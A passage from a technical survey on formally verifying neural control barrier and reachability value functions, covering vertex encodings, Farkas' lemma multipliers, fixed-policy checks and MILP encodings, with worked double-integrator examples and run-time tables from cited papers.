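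H = x2·p1 + |p2| − 0.25|p2| = x2·∂V/∂x1 + 0.75·|∂V/∂x2|.

In vertex form with α = 0, the query is to find x1, x2 and d such that

V(x1, x2) ≥ 0, |d| ≤ 0.25,

x2·p1 + p2 + d·p2 < 0 (full acceleration fails),

x2·p1 − p2 + d·p2 < 0 (full braking fails).

Now take the smallest network that could plausibly serve as V, with a single neuron:

V = 1 − x1 − max(0, x2).

It never exceeds g = 1 − x1, so it passes that requirement. At positive speeds it demands as many units of room as the cart has units of speed. There p1 = p2 = −1, and the rate of change of V is −x2 − u − d. At negative speeds p2 = 0 and the rate is −x2, which is positive. (At x2 = 0 the network has a kink and no gradient, so the query covers the two sides of it.)

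The next table gives the rate at two states for each pair of vertices.

| State | u = −1, d = −0.25 | u = −1, d = 0.25 | u = 1, d = −0.25 | u = 1, d = 0.25 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x2 = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.25 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| x1 = −1.5, x2 = 2 | −0.75 | −1.25 | −2.75 | −3.25 | −1.25 |

At the first state, V is 0.5. Under the worst disturbance, V changes at a rate of 0.25 with full braking and −1.75 with full acceleration. H is the larger of the two, 0.25, so the condition holds. The formula gives the same value, −0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25. Any u of −0.75 or less keeps V from falling, so full braking isn't necessary at this state.

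At the second state V is again 0.5, so the network classifies it as safe. But with d = 0.25 both inequalities hold, with values of −3.25 and −1.25, so the solver can return this state as a counterexample. The state is a real danger as well as a flaw in the proof, because the wall is 2.5 units away and a cart at speed 2 needs (2/3) × 4, or about 2.67, units to stop under the worst disturbance.

With α = 2.5, the network would pass at this state, because the margin H + αV is exactly zero. But at x1 = −1, x2 = 2, H is the same and V = 0, so the network fails there for every α.

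At positive speeds, H = 0.75 − x2, so the network fails wherever V ≥ 0 and the speed exceeds 0.75. For a domain with speeds up to 2, changing the network's one weight from 1 to 8/3 fixes this, since H becomes 2 − x2. However, the resulting certificate is very cautious, requiring 2.67 units of room at speed 1 when 0.67 is enough. More neurons would let V follow the parabola more closely.

### The vertex test in network verifiers

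Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the vertex test as a theorem. Their tutorial explains how to use α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier that splits a box wherever its bounds are too loose. Theorem 10 concerns control barrier functions, which satisfy the safety condition with a positive α and no disturbance. In the notation used so far, define

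B(x) = ∇V·f + max over vertices vᵢ of a·vᵢ + αV.

If U is a polytope and the box contains every state with V ≥ 0, then V is a control barrier function if and only if each x in the box has B(x) ≥ 0 or V(x) < 0. The condition V(x) < 0 exempts states in the box that lie outside the set V ≥ 0. It is needed because the verifier accepts only boxes, and this set usually has curved edges.

Because the theorem is an "if and only if" statement, the encoding is both sound and complete. The software is slightly stricter than the theorem because it accepts only strict inequalities, so it cannot verify a function with B(x) = 0 somewhere in the set. A disturbance with box limits would add −Σ sⱼ|∇V·Eⱼ| to B, and the equivalence would still hold by the same proof. The tutorial treats disturbances in a different theorem, for discrete-time systems under a fixed policy, where the disturbance is an extra input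 to the verifier alongside the state.

A counterexample query encodes the negation of the theorem's condition, which swaps "and" and "or". In a proof, the control vertices are alternatives, because only one has to satisfy the condition, while the condition must hold for every disturbance vertex. Li and colleagues check alternatives together, as entries of one vector, and accept a piece of the domain once any entry has a positive lower bound. They pass conditions that must all hold to the verifier one by one.

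In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) avoid listing the vertices of the control set. For box limits, whether or not they are centred at zero, they split the maximum into a separate maximum for each control input. They then bound the network's gradient and the dynamics by linear functions over small simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). On two networks with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.66 and 5.83 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820. In their longest run, they examined about three million regions in 36 minutes on an old graphics card with 6 GB of memory. None of these systems had a disturbance.

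Exact formulas can still give different results when a verifier works with bounds. Suppose the verifier has only the bounds −1 ≤ a ≤ 2 for a coefficient a over some region, and the control satisfies |u| ≤ 1. If it treats the vertices as alternatives, it needs one vertex that works on the whole region. Setting u = 1 guarantees a contribution of at least −1, and u = −1 guarantees at least −2, so the best guarantee is −1. Bounding |a| instead guarantees at least 0, because the control may switch from state to state within the region. The gap closes as the regions shrink. Taking the absolute value of the lower bound −1 would wrongly guarantee a contribution of 1, because a could be zero.

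### A certified double integrator

*Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) uses the endpoint formula in a completed proof. Its system is the cart without a disturbance, with |u| ≤ 1. The certified function W is based on a total cost over time instead of the lowest value of g. The cost is q(x) = −(0.5 − |x|) while the cart is inside a target of radius 0.5 and zero elsewhere, discounted by a factor e^(−s) after s time units. The input is chosen to minimize the total, so W is negative wherever the cart can reach the target. If the target is a set to avoid, this input acts as the disturbance, and negative values mean unsafe, as they do for V.

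The exact W satisfies

W = q + min over u of (x2·W1 + u·W2),

where W1 and W2 are its partial derivatives. The bracket is linear in u, so the minimum is at u = −1 or u = 1. The residual of a learned W is then

R = W − q − min{x2·W1 − W2, x2·W1 + W2} = W − q − x2·W1 + |W2|,

and the control has disappeared from it.

The network takes the two state variables and has two hidden layers of 40 sine neurons. The team trained it for 100,000 iterations with a loss that combined the residual R and a reinforcement learning error, which compares the value now with the value one time step (0.05) later. They then exported the network as an exact formula, differentiated it symbolically, and asked dReal to find a point in the square [−2.5, 2.5]² where |R| > 0.1. The formula also encoded the two cases of the cost and the choice of endpoint. With its tolerance set to 10⁻⁸, dReal found no such point, which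 proves that the residual is at most 0.1 on the whole square.

This network has 80 neurons, while the one in the CARe run had 16 but also took time as an input. As a check, the team solved the same equation numerically. The two solutions differed by about 0.01, mostly near the curve where the best input switches sign and near the edge of the square.

The tolerance of 0.1 is a fifth of the range of W, which runs from −0.5, for a cart at rest in the centre of the target, to 0. Even with a smaller tolerance, the certificate could not prove any state safe. Suppose the error in the learned W is at most ε, although deriving such a bound from a residual bound requires further conditions. The cost is never positive, so the true W is at most 0 and the learned W is at most ε. Solanki and colleagues enclose the reachable states from outside by the set where the learned W is at most ε, which is therefore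 always the entire square. This is correct in the example, because with unlimited time the cart can reach the target from anywhere. But for a system in which some states cannot reach the target, the certificate could prove some states unsafe but could still never prove one safe. This limitation comes from the choice of cost, not the endpoint formula.

### Bounding the residual for every control

The same paper offers a fallback for systems whose best control has no formula. The solver treats u as a variable, and the proof has to bound the residual for every allowed control. As the paper says, this is sound but conservative, and the cart example shows how conservative it is.

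Let A = W − q − x2·W1. The fallback requires |A − u·W2| ≤ ε for every u between −1 and 1. As u varies, A − u·W2 ranges from A − |W2| to A + |W2|, so its largest absolute value is |A| + |W2|. Therefore ε must be at least |W2|, however well the network fits. For the exact solution, R = 0, so A = −|W2| and the largest residual is 2|W2|, twice this lower bound.

The fallback residual can be large even for the exact solution. A cart at rest in the centre of the target has W = −0.5. A cart that passes the centre at speed 2.5 spends at most about 0.2 time units in the target and needs nearly 5 to come back, by which time the discount has removed more than 99% of the cost. Its W is therefore no lower than −0.06. This means W rises by at least 0.44 between speeds 0 and 2.5, so W2 must reach 0.17 somewhere in that range, where the exact solution has a fallback residual of at least 0.34. A solver with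 the threshold of 0.1 would reject the exact solution. Training on its counterexamples would make the network worse by pushing it towards a W that hardly depends on speed.

Declaring u as a variable like any other makes the query stronger than necessary. This is avoidable for control-affine dynamics with box limits, because the endpoint formula gives the exact residual with one extra comparison per input.

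### Runs with both players

A short search found no certified run for a neural HJI value function in which a control maximises and a disturbance minimises. Solanki and colleagues came close in CARe. Their software includes a pursuit example, but their certified run had no disturbance.

Wei and colleagues' verified runs include both a control and a disturbance, on six systems with two to eight state variables. With two-layer networks, checking that the Lyapunov function decreases took 0.7 seconds for the pendulum, about 8 minutes for a six-state quadrotor and 9.5 hours for an eight-state robot arm. But a trained policy supplies the control, so there is no maximum over u to encode, and a failed check may mean only that the policy is poor.

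The encoding is unlikely to limit such a run. For the cart, adding the disturbance changes only the coefficient of |∂V/∂x2| in the query, from 1 to 0.75. The cart would therefore be a weak test, because its two inputs act on the same variable and their absolute values merge into one. In the version from *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*, the disturbance acts on the position, and if its size is limited to s, the Hamiltonian is x2·∂V/∂x1 + |∂V/∂x2| − s|∂V/∂x1|. The two absolute-value terms enter with opposite signs and depend on different derivatives, so the solver has to resolve them separately.

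## Input limits handled by linear duality

Engineers usually describe actuators by their limits, not by the corners of a control set. Suppose two motors share a battery. Each can draw between 0 and 1 unit of power, and the battery can deliver at most s units in total:

0 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ 1, u₁ + u₂ ≤ s.

As the battery runs down, s falls, so the limit depends on the state. When s is 2 or more, the control set is a square with four corners. When s is between 1 and 2, the joint limit cuts off one corner of the square, leaving a shape with five. When s is 1 or less, the set has three corners. A query that lists corners therefore needs a different list for each range of s, and some corners, such as (1, s − 1), move with the state.

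The number of corners can also be a problem. If ten actuators each range from 0 to 1 and their total may not exceed 5.5, the control set has 21 limits but 1,898 corners.

Any such list of limits can be written as Au ≤ c, where each row of the matrix A and the matching entry of the vector c give one limit. Linear duality uses A and c directly to replace the statement "no control works" with the existence of a few nonnegative numbers, which a solver can search for.

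### Farkas' lemma

Farkas' lemma states that if a finite list of linear inequalities, all written with "≤", has no solution, then one can multiply each inequality by a nonnegative number and add the results to get zero on the left and a negative number on the right. For example, no number u satisfies both u ≤ 1 and u ≥ 2, because rewriting the second inequality as −u ≤ −2 and adding it to the first gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false.

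Clark (2022), in *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, gives the lemma as an either/or statement. For any matrix M and vector q, exactly one of these is true:

- there is a u with Mu ≤ q;
- there is a y ≥ 0 with yᵀM = 0 and yᵀq < 0.

The entries of y are called multipliers. The two statements cannot both hold, because if u satisfied every inequality, the weighted sum would imply that zero is at most a negative number. The lemma also states that one of them must hold, which is harder to prove.

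### From "no control works" to multipliers

Fix a state x, and leave out the disturbance for now. With α = 0, a control is good enough if ∇V·f + ∇V·Gu ≥ 0, or equivalently −∇V·Gu ≤ ∇V·f. Stacking this inequality on top of the actuator limits gives

(−∇V·G; A) u ≤ (∇V·f; c),

where the semicolon separates upper rows from lower ones. No control works at x exactly when this system has no solution. By Farkas' lemma, that happens exactly when there is a y ≥ 0 with

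yᵀ(−∇V·G; A) = 0 and yᵀ(∇V·f; c) < 0.

The solver now searches for x and y together, subject to V(x) ≥ 0, and the query no longer contains the quantifier "for every u". The lemma is an equivalence, so the encoding is sound and complete.

Let y₀ be the first multiplier and λ the vector of the others, one per limit. If the limits allow at least one control at x, y₀ cannot be zero, because λ alone would then prove that the limits contradict each other. The programmer can therefore divide by y₀, and the conditions become

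λᵀA = ∇V·G and ∇V·f + λᵀc < 0.

By linear duality, the largest value of ∇V·Gu under the input limits Au ≤ c equals the smallest value of λᵀc over all λ ≥ 0 with λᵀA = ∇V·G. A single such λ with λᵀc below the required value therefore proves that no allowed control reaches that value, so the query can search for one λ instead of quantifying over every control.

For one input with |u| ≤ 1, the limits are u ≤ 1 and −u ≤ 1, so A = (1; −1) and c = (1; 1). The equation becomes λ₁ − λ₂ = ∇V·G. The sum λ₁ + λ₂ is then at least |∇V·G|, and equals it when the smaller multiplier is zero. A suitable λ therefore exists exactly when

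∇V·f + |∇V·G| < 0,

which is the condition that the corner-point method gives.

The single-neuron network for the cart, V = 1 − x1 − max(0, x2), failed at x1 = −1.5, x2 = 2. There ∇V·f = −2 and ∇V·G = −1, so without a disturbance the safety inequality requires u ≤ −2. The braking limit is −u ≤ 1. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so the multipliers are 1 for the safety inequality, 1 for the braking limit and 0 for the acceleration limit. Of the two input limits, only the braking limit has a nonzero multiplier, so the designer can tell that the brakes are responsible. With the worst disturbance, d = 0.25, the requirement becomes u ≤ −2.25 and the sum becomes 0 ≤ −1.25, which matches the value of H found earlier.

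In general, the disturbance and a positive α change only the drift term, from ∇V·f to ∇V·f + ∇V·Ed + αV. The solver can treat d as another variable, as in the vertex query.

The lemma applies at one state at a time, so it also covers limits that vary with the state. In the battery example, suppose ∇V·G = (2, 1). With s = 1.5, the best control is (1, 0.5), which contributes 2.5. The multipliers for u₁ ≤ 1 and the joint limit are both 1, which gives the same value, 1 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 2.5. If s drops to 0.8, the best control moves to a different corner, (0.8, 0), but only the value of s changes in the query. If the limits could contradict each other at some state, the programmer should keep y₀ as a variable so that the query can correctly return that state as a counterexample.

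### Unlimited control

If the control has no limits, A and c are empty and y₀ is the only multiplier. The equation then requires ∇V·G = 0, and the query reduces to finding a state with

V(x) ≥ 0, ∇V·G = 0 and ∇V·f < 0.

Without input limits, a large enough control can raise V as fast as desired at any state where the control affects V's rate of change. The query is much easier than the one with limits, but it can certify a set that no real actuator can keep the system inside.

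For the cart without a disturbance, suppose the proposed value function is V = 1 − x1 − 0.01x2² at positive speeds and V = 1 − x1 otherwise. At positive speeds, ∇V·G = −0.02x2, which is not zero, so no counterexample exists there. At zero or negative speeds, ∇V·f = −x2, which is not negative, so the function passes. Yet it classifies a cart at x1 = 0.75, moving toward the wall at speed 5, as barely safe. To stop in the remaining 0.25 units, the cart needs a deceleration of 50, but its brakes supply only 1. The function would also pass with any positive coefficient in place of 0.01, however small.

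A failed check means that the function would be invalid even with the strongest actuator, but a given actuator may still be too weak when the check passes.

### The price of the multipliers

With y₀ = 1, duality adds one variable for each limit and one equation for each input. The vertex method adds no variables but needs one inequality for each corner. Which one is smaller depends on the shape of the control set:

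| Control set | Limits | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input between −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 inputs, separate limits | 12 | 64 |
| 10 inputs, separate limits | 20 | 1,024 |
| 10 inputs from 0 to 1, total at most 5.5 | 21 | 1,898 |
| 10 inputs, absolute values add up to at most 1 | 1,024 | 20 |

When each input has its own limit, the absolute-value formula avoids both lists. Extra variables also tend to add more computation than extra inequalities. A solver that splits its search domain into boxes has to split along every multiplier as well as every state variable, but it only has to evaluate an extra inequality in each box.

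Keeping y₀ in the query also adds m + 1 products for m inputs, because y₀ multiplies ∇V·f and every entry of ∇V·G. Setting y₀ = 1 removes all of these, but products such as λᵢcᵢ(x) remain if the input limits depend on the state.

Research on polynomial certificates provides a comparison, since one of its authors has used both methods. A polynomial that is a sum of squares is never negative, and convex optimisation can find such a sum if it exists. Dai and Permenter (2022), in *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints*, use this fact with corner points. They turn the safety condition around: if every corner vᵢ fails at a state, V must be negative there. To prove it, the optimiser looks for polynomials μ₀, μ₁, … that are themselves sums of squares and that make

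(1 + μ₀)(β − V) + Σ μᵢ·(∇V·(f + Gvᵢ) + αV)

a sum of squares, where β is a small negative constant. At a state where every corner fails, no term of the sum over i is positive, so β − V cannot be negative. The optimiser needs one unknown polynomial for each corner, but all of them are functions of the state alone.

The largest example is a quadrotor with 13 state variables, in which each rotor's thrust lies between 0 and 0.75 times the vehicle's weight. The task was stability, which uses the same method with the signs reversed, and each optimisation took about 615 seconds. The usual alternative, searching for a polynomial controller along with the certificate, took 11 seconds for a linear controller and 1,540 for a cubic one, and exhausted 128 GB of memory for a controller of degree five. In a smaller example, a pendulum has to reach the upright position with a torque of at most 4.6 N·m, although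 holding it horizontal takes about 4.9 N·m, so a certificate that ignored the limit would be worthless. With the limit included, each optimisation took about 0.15 seconds.

Two years later, in *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2024) switched to Farkas' lemma because checking corners is not exact when a single control must both keep the system safe and bring it closer to its goal. Suppose u lies between −1 and 1, safety requires u ≥ −0.5, and progress requires u ≤ 0.5. Then u = 0 satisfies both conditions, but neither u = −1 nor u = 1 does. With duality, the second condition is another row in the system of linear inequalities, with its own multiplier.

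The drawback is that the multipliers become variables of the polynomials. To keep them nonnegative, Dai and colleagues write each one as a square, which adds 2 to the degree of every term it multiplies. Four rotors with separate limits add ten multipliers to the 13 state variables, which raises the number of coefficients in a general polynomial of degree 4 from 2,380 in 13 variables to 17,550 in 23. The approach is still in use. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also combines Farkas' lemma with sums of squares.

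SMT solvers accept functions other than polynomials, but the multipliers slow them down too. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2025) checks safety and stability together for unlimited controls. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) adds control limits. It requires the multipliers to add up to 1, which keeps each between 0 and 1 and gives the solver a bounded domain. It also includes a version for controls in a ball, where one multiplier for the radius replaces those for the individual limits.

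With the closed formula for separate limits, dReal checked safety alone in 0.07 and 0.05 seconds in Liu's two examples. Checking both conditions with multipliers took 166 and 75 seconds, although the systems have only two and three state variables. Part of the difference comes from the harder condition, but Liu attributes the increase over the earlier paper to the extra variables.

His version of the lemma uses strict inequalities, including for the actuator limits. This makes no difference when the limits allow a range of settings. But if a state-dependent limit allows an actuator only one setting, no control satisfies the strict inequalities, so the lemma rejects the function even if that setting is safe.

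### Neural networks, piece by piece

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, brought Farkas' lemma to neural networks. Each neuron in a ReLU network computes max(0, z) for some z, so it is either off or linear. Fixing which neurons are on makes the whole network linear, and the network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided pieces with a constant ∇V on each. Zhang and colleagues check only the pieces that contain part of the boundary V = 0, since a trajectory cannot leave the safe set without crossing it. Their method has three steps:

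1. Cut the domain into small cubes, compute bounds on V in each, and keep the cubes where V could be zero.
2. In each of these cubes, find the neurons that might switch, list the possible on/off patterns, and use linear programs to discard every pattern whose piece does not meet the boundary.
3. On each remaining piece, solve a nonlinear program for the state x and the multipliers y that make yᵀ(∇V·f; c) as small as possible. A negative value is a counterexample.

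A separate program checks that the boundary stays out of the avoided set. Further programs cover the places where pieces meet, because V has kinks there.

The constant gradient simplifies the third step. If G, A and c are also constant, the best contribution of the control is the same number throughout the piece. One small linear program can compute it, leaving only ∇V·f(x) to minimise over the piece.

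The following table gives some of the run times in seconds. The aircraft must turn to avoid a tree trunk, and the spacecraft must stay within a certain range of distances from another satellite.

| System | States | Neurons | Pieces | Listing pieces | Checking them | Total | dReal and Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 32 | 20 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.27; over 3 hours |
| Darboux | 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 107.63 | 0.81 | 108.44 | both over 3 hours |
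| Aircraft | 3 | 32 | 436 | 6.94 | 0.40 | 7.35 | both over 6 hours |
| Aircraft | 3 | 64 + 64 | 6,545 | 11,730 | 18 | 11,749 | both over 6 hours |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 32 per layer | 207,405 | 12,108 | 1,798 | 13,906 | not applicable |

This was a large advance in 2023. On the Darboux system, a standard polynomial benchmark, dReal ran for more than three hours with 64 neurons, while the new method handled 1,024 in under two minutes. Almost all of that time went into listing the pieces. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 32 neurons in one layer, the boundary crosses 20 pieces in two dimensions and 436 in three. The spacecraft run took almost four hours.

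The theory covers actuator limits of the form Au ≤ c, but the run times do not show how much time these limits add. The Darboux system has no control input, so the run with 1,024 neurons only had to check the sign of ∇V·f. The aircraft and the spacecraft have controls, but the paper does not state A or c for either. The comparison with SMT solvers is also uneven for the aircraft, because the SMT check assumed a fixed controller, which caused a false alarm in one case.

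### Faster enumeration and reliable answers

Zhang and colleagues derive an exact condition, but their proof in a given run is only as reliable as the nonlinear solver. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, point out that such solvers often stop at a suboptimal solution. Here, a solver that does so can miss a counterexample and wrongly report a proof.

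A solver that improves its solution in small steps is more likely to get stuck at a harmless state, while a dangerous one lies elsewhere on the piece, if nothing fixes the scale of the multipliers. The programs in the supplement to the 2023 paper do not fix it. Setting y = 0 therefore satisfies the multiplier conditions at every state and gives the value zero, which counts as safe. Changing x from there has no effect on the value, so the solver can get stuck. Fixing y₀ = 1 rules out y = 0, though the solver can still stop at a poor local minimum of ∇V·f.

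Ren and colleagues instead use the optimiser to search for negative values. Any negative value it finds is a genuine violation, so the certificate is false. If it finds none, they pass the piece to dReal for a proof. For linear systems, the optimisation is a linear program, so its answer is already reliable.

The new condition also reduces the number of cases. Where n pieces meet, the earlier method may have to check up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of them. The new condition is checked on each piece separately, and pieces that the boundary touches only at an edge or corner can be skipped. To find the pieces, the program starts from one point with V > 0 and one with V < 0 and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it reaches the boundary. It then moves from piece to piece through shared faces, and finds them all if the boundary is connected.

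Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks on four systems with two to six state variables. They proved 17 certificates valid and 7 false. The 2023 method verified 5 of the 24, all in two dimensions, and otherwise returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. The running time fell from 135 seconds to 5 for a network with 32 neurons in three dimensions, and from 4,381 seconds to 348 for one with two layers of 8 neurons in six dimensions. A network with two layers of 12 neurons in six dimensions still took more than eight and a half hours.

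None of these systems has a control input. But the method for finding pieces depends only on the network, so it could supply the pieces for a Farkas check with actuator limits. The check would apply directly inside each piece. Where pieces meet, a single control may have to satisfy the safety inequality for several gradients at once, and the query would then need a separate multiplier for each gradient.

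## Checking one fixed control policy

Corner points and multipliers both deal with all the allowed controls at once. A proof needs only one working control at each state, however, so the designer can name it in advance. A policy π assigns a control π(x) to every state x. Substituting u = π(x) into the safety condition gives

for every x with V(x) ≥ 0 and every d in D, ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x), d) ≥ −αV(x).

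Substituting a fixed policy for u removes "there is a u" from the condition, so a counterexample is a state x and a disturbance d that break the inequality. The substitution doesn't require control-affine dynamics. It also works in discrete time, where checking only the corner points of the control set generally fails because V at the next state may not be affine in u.

### Sound, but only as good as the policy

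If the inequality holds with u = π(x) and π(x) is an allowed control, then some allowed control satisfies the inequality, so a passed check proves the safety condition. If the policy outputs a deceleration of 2 but the brakes can supply only 1, the check can pass even though the safety condition fails. Designers usually prevent this by clipping the policy's output to the actuator limits. For limits of −1 and 1, the clipped value of z is −1 + max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1), which takes two ReLU neurons.

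The check is complete only if π picks a working control wherever one exists. For the cart, the function V that equals 1 − x1 − x2² at positive speeds is a valid certificate, but the check fails if the policy brakes in proportion to speed, with u = −2x2 clipped at −1. At x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.2, V is 0.06 and the policy brakes with only 0.4. Against d = 0.25, V changes at a rate of −0.14, so the check fails with α = 0. It also fails with any positive α, because the rate is the same at x1 = 0.96, where V = 0. Full braking would raise V at a rate of 0.1.

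The policy really is dangerous, because against a steady d = 0.25 the cart slows only to a speed of 0.125 and rolls into the wall. But the fault is in the policy, not in V, because every V of this family that meets the true requirement passes with the policy "always brake fully".

A counterexample can thus result from a bad V or a bad policy. For control-affine dynamics with box limits, the designer can tell which by evaluating H at the returned state with the absolute-value formula. If H + αV is zero or positive there, a better control exists and the fault is in π.

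Zhang and colleagues report such a case. Their aircraft flies at constant speed past a tree trunk of radius 0.2, and the control is its turn rate. They gave dReal a value network with 32 neurons and a hand-designed steering law, and dReal returned the state (−0.20, 0, −0.73), where the first two numbers are the position and the third is the heading. At this state, V is 0.0033 and the drift alone changes it at a rate of +0.0095, so flying straight would pass the check. The steering law makes the rate −1.30, so the check fails.

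At this state the aircraft is right beside the trunk but already heading away from it. The steering law commands a turn rate of about 1.4, and each unit of turn rate lowers V by about 0.93 per unit of time. Any turn rate below about 0.01 would pass, including every turn in the other direction. The steering law would pass here only if α were almost 400. The same network passed the check by Zhang and colleagues, which leaves the control free.

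### Reading the policy off the gradient, or training one

Givens and colleagues note that a value function can also supply the optimal control policy. For control-affine dynamics with box limits, this policy is the bang-bang rule behind the absolute-value formula. It sets each input to the limit that matches the sign of ∇V·Gᵢ. Checking with this policy is therefore the same as checking H, and the check is complete.

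The rule has to use the gradient of the candidate V, even if the true optimal policy is known. Suppose a candidate for the cart also falls to zero at speed −1, perhaps because the training data end there. Full braking is the best way to avoid the wall, but at speed −1 it pushes the cart out of the certified set. The rule based on the candidate's gradient pushes the cart forward there and passes the check.

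The bang-bang rule also has drawbacks. The query must contain the gradient of V, and the control jumps wherever ∇V·Gᵢ changes sign, which a ReLU network can't reproduce exactly because it is continuous. The gradient also describes only the immediate effect of a control, so with discrete time steps the rule may overshoot, and the check is no longer complete.

A trained policy network avoids these problems, but it may output poor control inputs at some states. If it uses ReLU neurons, a mixed-integer program can encode it exactly, although *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that the computation required often forces researchers to use sound but incomplete relaxations.

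In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) train a network Q(x, u) to rate the safety of taking control u at state x. The proof must show that whenever Q rates a pair (x, u) as safe, the next state has some control u′ that Q also rates as safe. They train a second network, the policy, to pick the highest-rated u′ and use its choice in the proof. This is sound because the best control is rated at least as high as the one the policy picks.

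During training they do the opposite, using interval arithmetic to compute an optimistic bound on the best rating. A violation that remains under an optimistic bound must be real, so training never corrects a false alarm. Between training and the final proof, the safe set shrank by 10% for a unicycle, by 33% for a double integrator, and by amounts in between for a robot arm and a two-dimensional double integrator. Some of this shrinkage may come from real violations that the optimistic bound missed, so the shrinkage due to the policy itself may be smaller.

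### Two conditions in discrete time

Yang and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025, used a fixed policy to verify neural value functions on nine control tasks. Their systems move in discrete steps. Write F(x) = f(x, π(x)) for the next state under the policy. With the signs converted, they check two conditions for every x in a box of states:

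1. if V(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0;
2. if V(x) ≥ 0, then V(F(x)) ≥ 0.

The first condition ensures that every state in the certified set satisfies the constraints, and the second keeps the next state in the set. By induction, a system that starts with V ≥ 0 and follows π satisfies the constraints at every later step, counting states with g = 0 as allowed. Because V has not been checked outside the box, the argument also requires the system to stay inside it, which Clement and colleagues assume explicitly.

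The conditions depend only on the signs of V and g, so they are more lenient than the continuous-time inequality with α = 0. For example, with the single-neuron network V = 1 − x1 − max(0, x2), full braking, no disturbance and a time step of 0.1, V drops from 0.5 to 0.4 in one step from x1 = −1.5, x2 = 2. This state is a counterexample to the continuous-time inequality with α = 0, but it passes here because V is still positive. The network still fails because V drops from 0 to −0.1 in one step from x1 = −1, x2 = 2.

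The exact value function of the policy satisfies V(x) = min{g(x), V(F(x))}. Yang and colleagues don't try to verify this equation, because a trained network almost never satisfies it exactly. They do train on a version of it,

V(x) = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{g(x), V(F(x))}, with γ = 0.9,

because repeated updates converge to a unique solution when γ is below 1. However, the discount makes the solution too optimistic. Suppose g is 1 until a crash and −1 from then on. The discounted value k steps before the crash is 1 − 2 × 0.9ᵏ, which is already positive at k = 7. Even a perfect fit would therefore classify a doomed state as safe, so the network needs correction after this first stage.

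### From two conditions to one quadrant

A verification query concerns the outputs of a single network, but each of the two conditions involves two functions and an "if". Yang and colleagues therefore stack the two functions into one network with two outputs, y1 and y2:

- for the constraints, (y1, y2) = (V(x), g(x));
- for the next step, (y1, y2) = (V(x), V(F(x))).

In both cases a violation means that y1 is at least zero and y2 is negative. On a plot of y2 against y1, this is the lower right quadrant. The query is whether any x in the box produces outputs in that quadrant. For the single-neuron network, x1 = −1, x2 = 2 gives (y1, y2) = (0, −0.1), which is a violation, and x1 = −1.5, x2 = 2 gives (0.5, 0.4), which is not.

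Yang and colleagues solve the query with MILP, where whole-number variables record which ReLU neurons are on. Take a neuron with input z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose that bound propagation has established ℓ ≤ z ≤ h over the whole box. If ℓ ≥ 0 the neuron is always on and y = z, and if h ≤ 0 it is always off and y = 0. Otherwise the program adds a variable β that can only be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

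y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hβ, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − β).

With β = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. With β = 0, the first and third force y = 0. If the solver picks the wrong β, the inequalities contradict each other. For example, with z = 1.5 and β = 0, y would have to be at least 1.5 and at most 0.

The encoding is exact, but it requires the value network, constraint function, dynamics and policy to be piecewise linear. Yang and colleagues use linear policies with clipped outputs for eight tasks and a trained policy for the ninth. They train ReLU networks to approximate any nonlinear dynamics or constraints, so the proofs hold for the approximations. They treat these as the systems under study and leave the gap to the original equations for future work.

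The value and dynamics networks each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The next-step query contains the value network twice, once for x and once for F(x), so for a task with nonlinear dynamics it has 192 neurons, not counting those that clip the policy. Each neuron that bound propagation cannot fix as active or inactive adds a binary variable.

Because MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, the query can also return states with y2 = 0, which are not real violations. Solvers also tolerate small numerical errors, so in practice V at the next state has to exceed zero by a small margin.

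### Nine tasks

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Cersyve-9, consists of a double integrator, a pendulum, a unicycle and a point mass that must avoid an obstacle, a car that keeps its lane, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, a pole balanced on a cart, a three-joint robot arm that must not hit a wall, and a walking robot dog. They obtained a proof for all nine systems on an eight-core desktop processor.

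| Task | States | Dynamics | Fine-tuning (s) | Verifier calls | Final proof (s) | Safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | 28.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | nonlinear | 31.4 | 1 | 3.9 | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | nonlinear | 175.0 | 1 | 11.6 | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 184.7 | 4 | 1.4 | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | nonlinear | 55.3 | 1 | 2.9 | 91% |
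| Pole on a cart | 4 | nonlinear | 83.3 | 1 | 171.5 | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | nonlinear | 321.7 | 4 | 48.2 | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | nonlinear | 333.7 | 2 | 311.9 | 87% |
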